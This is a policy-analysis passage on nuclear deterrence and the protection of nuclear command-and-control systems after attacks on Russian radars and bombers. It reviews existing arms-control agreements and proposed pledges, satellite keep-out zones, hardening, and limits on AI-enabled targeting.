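The case for such threats is that the punishment would be so large that they can work even if hardly anyone believes them. An attacker should hold back if p × C is greater than G, where p is the chance of a nuclear reply, C the damage it would do and G the gain from the attack. If a nuclear reply would do Ukraine 1,000 times as much damage as it gained by hitting a radar, a one in 500 chance of a reply should be enough to deter it. Vagueness also helps, since an attacker who does not know where the threshold for a nuclear reply lies may stay well below it.

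Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who led the American team that negotiated New START, argues in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, reposted by the Turkish site Kritik Bakış, 2026) that Ukraine ignored Russia's threat of a nuclear reply to conventional attacks on its strategic assets, and that Russia's ambiguity turned out to be "a cover for caution". Moscow answered Ukraine's Spiderweb attack with 400 drones and 40 missiles against Kyiv and did not follow up with open nuclear threats.

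Gottemoeller thinks empty messages of this kind are harmful because they may convince enemies that the whole nuclear force is a bluff, or put leaders under unbearable pressure to follow through. She wants nuclear-armed states to revise their declaratory policy and rely more on denial, which means defending and hardening targets so that attacks fail.

Her reading of the Russian text is too broad, though. The condition covers attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt retaliation, not attacks on any strategic asset, and a few bombers do not obviously qualify. If Spiderweb did not meet the condition, Russia's restraint was consistent with its doctrine, and the operation is weaker evidence about whether the threat was empty. Armavir is a better test, but even there Moscow could have concluded that its ability to retaliate was never in doubt. Ukraine could not have known in advance that Russia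 would read its own text so narrowly, and it went ahead both times, so her point about Ukrainian behaviour is stronger than her point about Russian bluffing.

Gottemoeller's other cases are weaker tests of a declared threat. Iran targeted Israel's reactor at Dimona in March 2026, and Israel made no nuclear threat in response. But Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons and has not published conditions for using them, so the attack could not have met a declared condition for nuclear use. She also cites the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) reports that analysts from both countries concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had.

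An article in Responsible Statecraft explains the same events differently. It argues that nuclear threats are most credible when a state believes its survival is at stake, and that neither the war in Ukraine nor America's war with Iran threatened the survival of the nuclear-armed state. Enemies attacked many targets, but on this view they stayed within unstated limits that nobody seriously tested. American intelligence agencies had likewise concluded that Moscow would be most likely to use nuclear weapons if the Russian state or regime faced an existential threat.

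This may well be right, but it is hard to check, because a limit that everyone respects leaves no evidence. Ukraine later shifted its operations against large radars to sites with a clearer role in the war, possibly because of such a limit, but American pressure or the earlier targets' lack of military value would explain the change just as well. Gottemoeller herself accepts that nuclear weapons still restrain the biggest players. Russia has kept off NATO territory throughout the war, and NATO has increased its aid to Ukraine in careful steps.

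Loss and Westgaard make that last point much more strongly, arguing that Russia's arsenal has already held back Western support. Governments hesitated over particular weapons and their use, and refused to send troops or to protect Ukraine's skies with their own fighters. If so, the Russian doctrine was aimed mainly at Western governments, and the joint-attack rule makes good sense as a message to Washington, Paris and London, though little as a way of stopping Ukrainian drones. The rule's record with those governments is also mixed. Biden had approved the longer-range missile strikes despite Putin's preview of the rule, though he had taken many months to do so.

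Two unanswered attacks also reveal less than they seem to. Suppose an observer is evenly split between two beliefs, that Russia would never answer such an attack with nuclear weapons, and that it would do so one time in ten. After Armavir and Spiderweb, the second belief should still have a probability of

0.5 × 0.9² / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5) ≈ 45%

Even after ten unanswered attacks, the probability of the second belief would be about 26 per cent. If that belief were instead that Russia would respond half the time, two unanswered attacks would cut its probability to 20 per cent. Ukraine's experience is therefore strong evidence against the view that Russia usually carries out its threats, but hardly any evidence against the view that it occasionally might. Clary made the same point after the Indian strikes on Pakistan with a comparison to Russian roulette.

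Critics also worry that states will feel bound to carry out their own threats. Opponents of the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said it lowered the threshold for nuclear use by adding to the list of attacks that might justify it. Officials answered that they had only clarified existing policy and that clarity would prevent miscalculation. A public list does make inaction more awkward, because a president who has named warning satellites as a possible trigger has to explain why losing one does not matter.

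Russia's mass-launch condition is dangerous because it refers to data on weapons that have taken off and crossed the border, so Russia could act on it before anything landed. Russian operators could not tell by radar whether a cruise missile was nuclear or conventional, just as Pakistani officers could not with the BrahMos. The condition could therefore lead Russia to decide on a nuclear response when it knows least about the attack. However, Ukraine's raids have repeatedly met a literal reading of the condition, and Russian officers have presumably learned to see drone swarms as routine.

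Russia seems to have come closest to nuclear use in a situation that had little to do with any of these clauses. The Carnegie Endowment examined Voice of America's count of 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024 and found that most were frightening talk or symbolic gestures, without any change in the readiness of nuclear forces. The exception came in late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of short-range nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian advances around Kherson. Gottemoeller attributes Putin's restraint to a combination of advice from his own commanders, public pressure from China and India, and probably private warnings from Washington.

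In the autumn of 2022, Russia's stricter 2020 doctrine was in force, and a retreat from Kherson did not endanger the existence of the Russian state. In the summer of 2025, after Russia had loosened the doctrine in 2024, Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers and Russia replied with conventional weapons. An adversary relying on the doctrine to predict Moscow's behaviour would have worried too little in 2022 and too much in 2025.

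## Proposals to put nuclear command systems off limits

Nuclear threats did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russia's radars and bombers, so some specialists propose protecting such systems through agreements instead. Rival governments have already promised not to interfere with parts of each other's nuclear systems, or at least to report trouble with them. None of those promises forbade any of the attacks since 2024, mostly because Ukraine and Iran were not among the governments that made them.

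### What the existing promises cover

| Promise | Made by | What it requires | Bearing on the attacks since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident agreement, 1971 | United States, Soviet Union | Immediate notice of interference with missile-warning systems, if it could lead to nuclear war between the two | Might have required a Russian notice after Armavir |
| Non-attack pact, 1988 | India, Pakistan | No damage to installations that hold nuclear material | Did not cover Nur Khan |
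| Dangerous military activities agreement, 1989 | United States, Soviet Union | No harmful interference with command networks by nearby forces in peacetime | None |
| New START, 2010 (expired 2026) | United States, Russia | No interference with the means of verifying the treaty | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |

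The 1971 agreement comes closest to addressing the problem, and Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists it as in force in January 2020. It does not ban attacks on warning systems, but a Russian message after the Armavir strike would have let Washington explain that it had not ordered the attack. No such message is publicly known. Moscow may have seen no risk of nuclear war, in which case the agreement did not require it to send one.

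The 1989 agreement has the most explicit language on command systems. Its text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), defines interference as anything that hampers, interrupts or limits the signals and systems controlling a party's forces. A party that is told of interference and finds that it is the cause must stop quickly. But the rule applies only in peacetime, to forces operating near each other, and only where the interference could hurt people or damage equipment. "Equipment" means ships, aircraft and ground hardware, and the definition of aircraft excludes spacecraft, so the agreement's rule on lasers does not cover blinding a warning satellite. Officials at the time said the pact referred only to unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*.

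India and Pakistan have the best record of keeping their promise not to attack nuclear installations. They have exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear facilities every January for more than three decades, even during crises, according to the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024). *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, which draws on declassified documents and interviews, found that both had complied in peace and in conflict. The pact, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), forbids "any action" aimed at damaging a nuclear installation, which would include a drone strike or a cyberattack. But it covers only reactors, fuel plants and other places that hold nuclear or radioactive material, so it does not protect the air base at Nur Khan or an office that runs an arsenal.

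Read literally, the India-Pakistan pact might protect a warhead store, since it covers nuclear material "in any form". In practice, the two governments list civilian sites, and each has questioned whether the other's list is complete, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. The pact came under strain in April 2025 when, after the Pahalgam attack, Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its agreements with India, ThePrint reported.

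American and Soviet negotiators first protected satellites in 1972, when each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", the satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to check compliance from outside. New START repeated the promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) argues that the promise also gave both governments confidence that nobody was attacking their warning systems, and that analysts who now see a warning satellite go blind could suspect a coming attack. The promise protected warning satellites only indirectly, however. CSIS's *A New Era* notes that the clause concerned verifying the treaty, and that launch-detection satellites help with that mainly by observing missile tests.

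After New START expired on 5 February 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said that neither country had any remaining obligations under it, SpaceWar reported. Putin had offered to respect the treaty's central limits for another year, but Trump did not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Those limits cover the number of weapons, so accepting the offer would not by itself have preserved the promise about satellites.

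The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* warned that the formal bans on interference would expire with New START. One older ban may survive in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and renews itself every five years unless one side gives notice. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist at the Stimson Center, pointed out before the Senate approved New START that the 1974 treaty has the same noninterference clause. But the clause protects only the means of verifying the test limit, so it gives little protection to a satellite that watches for missile launches.

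The Biden–Xi statement concerns how each country decides to use its own weapons. It places no restriction on attacking the other's sensors.

### A pledge not to attack NC3

Su and colleagues want states to ensure that drones and other uncrewed weapons never target nuclear infrastructure. They also suggest rules of behaviour modelled on the 1989 agreement and on a 1972 agreement that keeps American and Russian warships and aircraft from provoking each other. A Russia Matters essay suggests the 1989 agreement's language on command networks as a starting point for rules on cyber operations. Neither proposal includes a draft text, but the India–Pakistan pact shows how such an agreement could work. Each side would list the protected sites, promise not to attack them by any means and update the list every year.

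A missile or drone strike on a listed site would be easy to detect and usually easy to attribute, but a cyber intrusion might stay hidden for years. Because spies and saboteurs use the same access, the pledge would have to ban intrusion altogether, which intelligence agencies would resist.

The hardest part of these proposals is drawing up the list of protected systems. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) counted more than 200 acquisition programmes in the American NC3 network. If the United States listed them all, it would shield much of the equipment it uses in conventional war. China, for example, would have to leave American warning satellites alone even while they helped to shoot down its conventional missiles. Governments would also have a reason to move valuable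 conventional equipment into protected sites. A short list, however, would show an enemy which sites matter most. Pakistan, which has long feared a decapitation strike, is unlikely to give India the coordinates of its command bunkers.

The pledge would also not bind a state like Ukraine, for which a Russian military radar is an ordinary target under the law of war. The India–Pakistan pact has useful wording here, since it also forbids "encouraging or participating in" an attack, "directly or indirectly". A similar clause between the United States and Russia would have barred American help with a strike on Armavir, the kind of involvement Rogozin suspected. But Russia might have treated all American intelligence support for Ukraine as a breach.

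A pledge would also change what a country can infer from losing a sensor. The illustrative figures used earlier for China's satellites assume a 1 per cent initial chance of a nuclear strike. If a pledge cut the chance that a conventional attacker disables the satellite from 50 to 10 per cent, losses would become nearly five times rarer, but each one would raise the estimated chance of a nuclear strike to 8 per cent instead of 2. The pledge would make a war calmer while the parties kept it, but an attack that broke it would be more dangerous than the same attack without a pledge.

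### A narrower pledge on high-altitude satellites

Acton and two Carnegie colleagues proposed in 2021 that China, Russia and the United States keep their spacecraft out of zones around one another's high-altitude satellites. Other proposals are less specific. The Council on Foreign Relations wants any new talks with Russia to renew the promise not to interfere with verification satellites, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes including that promise in an interim agreement that relies on satellites instead of on-site inspections. CSIS suggests that Washington and Beijing hold regular talks on space security, which could cover interference with sensitive satellites.

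A keep-out zone works by buying time. A spacecraft usually approaches a geostationary satellite from a slightly lower orbit, where it moves faster and catches up. The distance it gains in a day is roughly

s ≈ 3π × Δh

where Δh is the difference in height between the two orbits. A craft 50 kilometres lower gains about 470 kilometres a day, so it would take about a day to cross a zone 500 kilometres deep. It could come faster by burning more fuel, but that would make its purpose harder to deny. Ground telescopes and radars could detect the intrusion, and the owner could move the satellite or demand an explanation before anything happened to it.

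The zone would not protect satellites from a laser or jammer on the ground, so the agreement would also need to ban interference. If something flooded a satellite's sensor with light, the owner would notice but might struggle to prove who did it or that it was deliberate.

Even so, the zones around satellites in geostationary orbit look like the most workable of the pledges. Few states can reach that orbit, so it matters less that Ukraine or Iran would not sign. If the zones covered every satellite there, China would not have to reveal which of its "communication technology test satellites" carry warning sensors. China would give up a way to weaken American missile defences but gain some protection for its own thin network. A formal treaty with Russia is unlikely, since CSIS doubts that the Senate would ratify one while Putin is in office, but a political commitment would not need Senate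 approval.

### Separation, spare sensors and hardening

A state can also protect its command system without an international agreement, for example by separating nuclear from conventional functions so that an enemy can fight a conventional war without attacking nuclear systems. The US Space Force plans to do this for communications. One new set of satellites will take over the nuclear traffic that AEHF carries today, and a separate programme will handle protected tactical traffic. Pakistan's Army Rocket Force may similarly separate conventional from nuclear missiles.

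Separating nuclear from conventional command systems leaves no breach to detect, but rivals have to believe in the separation, and they cannot tell from an encrypted signal what kind of order it carries. Separation also costs money and removes spare routes for messages. An attacker planning a nuclear first strike would know which satellites to hit, and losing a satellite used only for nuclear command would cause more alarm. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that AI software could spread from conventional networks into nuclear ones, so separate hardware would not be enough if both systems relied on the same models.

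More sensors would make the loss of any one less serious. If a Chinese satellite over the Pacific had a 30 per cent chance of failing in a war, the chance of three such satellites all failing would be only about 3 per cent, assuming the failures were independent. An attacker would go after all three, so the real benefit would be smaller, but the attack would take more time and effort. Rivals could also share warning data. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre in Moscow for this, but it never opened.

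Gottemoeller's advice to defend and harden targets applies to ground stations. A Voronezh radar's antenna has to face open sky, but Russia can protect the radar's control rooms and power supply and post air defences around the site. Such defences would have done more against Ukraine's drones than any pledge among nuclear powers.

Apart from cost, the main objection to adding American warning sensors is that they also guide missile defences. Russia insists that arms control must cover missile defence and space, and the United States is building a national missile shield called Golden Dome. Moscow and Beijing would therefore see new sensors as part of that shield, and could build more missiles in response.

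A state can also reduce its need for early warning. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urges the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Losing a radar would then matter less, but a government that relies on silo missiles would have to accept that many of them might not survive a first strike.

### Limits on AI targeting

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. For targeting, this could mean giving software such as Maven a list of sites, including warning radars and nuclear headquarters, that it cannot propose as targets without a senior officer's approval. A military could adopt such a rule on its own, and it would help most in a large air campaign, where software produces targets faster than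 officers can consider each one's nuclear role.

Outsiders could hardly verify a rule that bars targeting software from selecting listed nuclear command sites, because they cannot inspect the software or tell from a destroyed radar whether a person or a program chose it. The list would also protect only sites whose nuclear role the attacker already knew. An American planner could exclude Russia's large warning radars but might not recognise a Chinese communications node that also carries nuclear orders.

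A limit on AI alone would also not cover the attacks that have happened, since Ukraine and Iran could hit large radars without AI. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure and writes that India launched such an attack in 2025. He gives no evidence for the claim about India, and neither published descriptions of the BrahMos missile's guidance nor the damage at Nur Khan supports it. A rule protecting certain targets from any weapon would be simpler and more useful. Su and colleagues also mention export controls, which might slow a poorer state's access to guidance software but would not have affected Ukraine's own drones.

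### Diplomacy in late 2026

Diplomats have concentrated on keeping AI out of launch decisions. At the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), states including France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States endorsed a document calling for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, opposed by the United States and Russia, on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution covers AI in a state's own system, not attacks on another state's.

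According to Su and colleagues, the United States dropped the principle of human control from a 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking other countries' support, because officials from non-nuclear states feared that it might legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has not formally stated the principle, although the commander of its missile forces has called replacing humans in the decision "currently impractical".

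The text that comes closest to addressing attacks on NC3 is a working paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference, submitted in April 2025 by the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that promotes disarmament. The group warns that weapons against satellites could threaten the integrity of nuclear command systems, but the paper is not binding. Writing in September, after the conference, Kimball still described the principle of human control over launches as the best that diplomacy had produced. In July, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts had appealed from Rome for governments to go further.

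Talks that could produce a pledge on NC3 have barely begun. Washington proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability after New START expired, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Kimball finds that it has not engaged constructively with Russia or China since. He urged Trump and Xi to open talks on AI and nuclear weapons at their September summit in Washington. Afterwards the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Su and colleagues had recommended hotlines of this kind, particularly for India and Pakistan. If Washington and Beijing used the channel to explain a damaged warning satellite, it would serve the same purpose as the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow.
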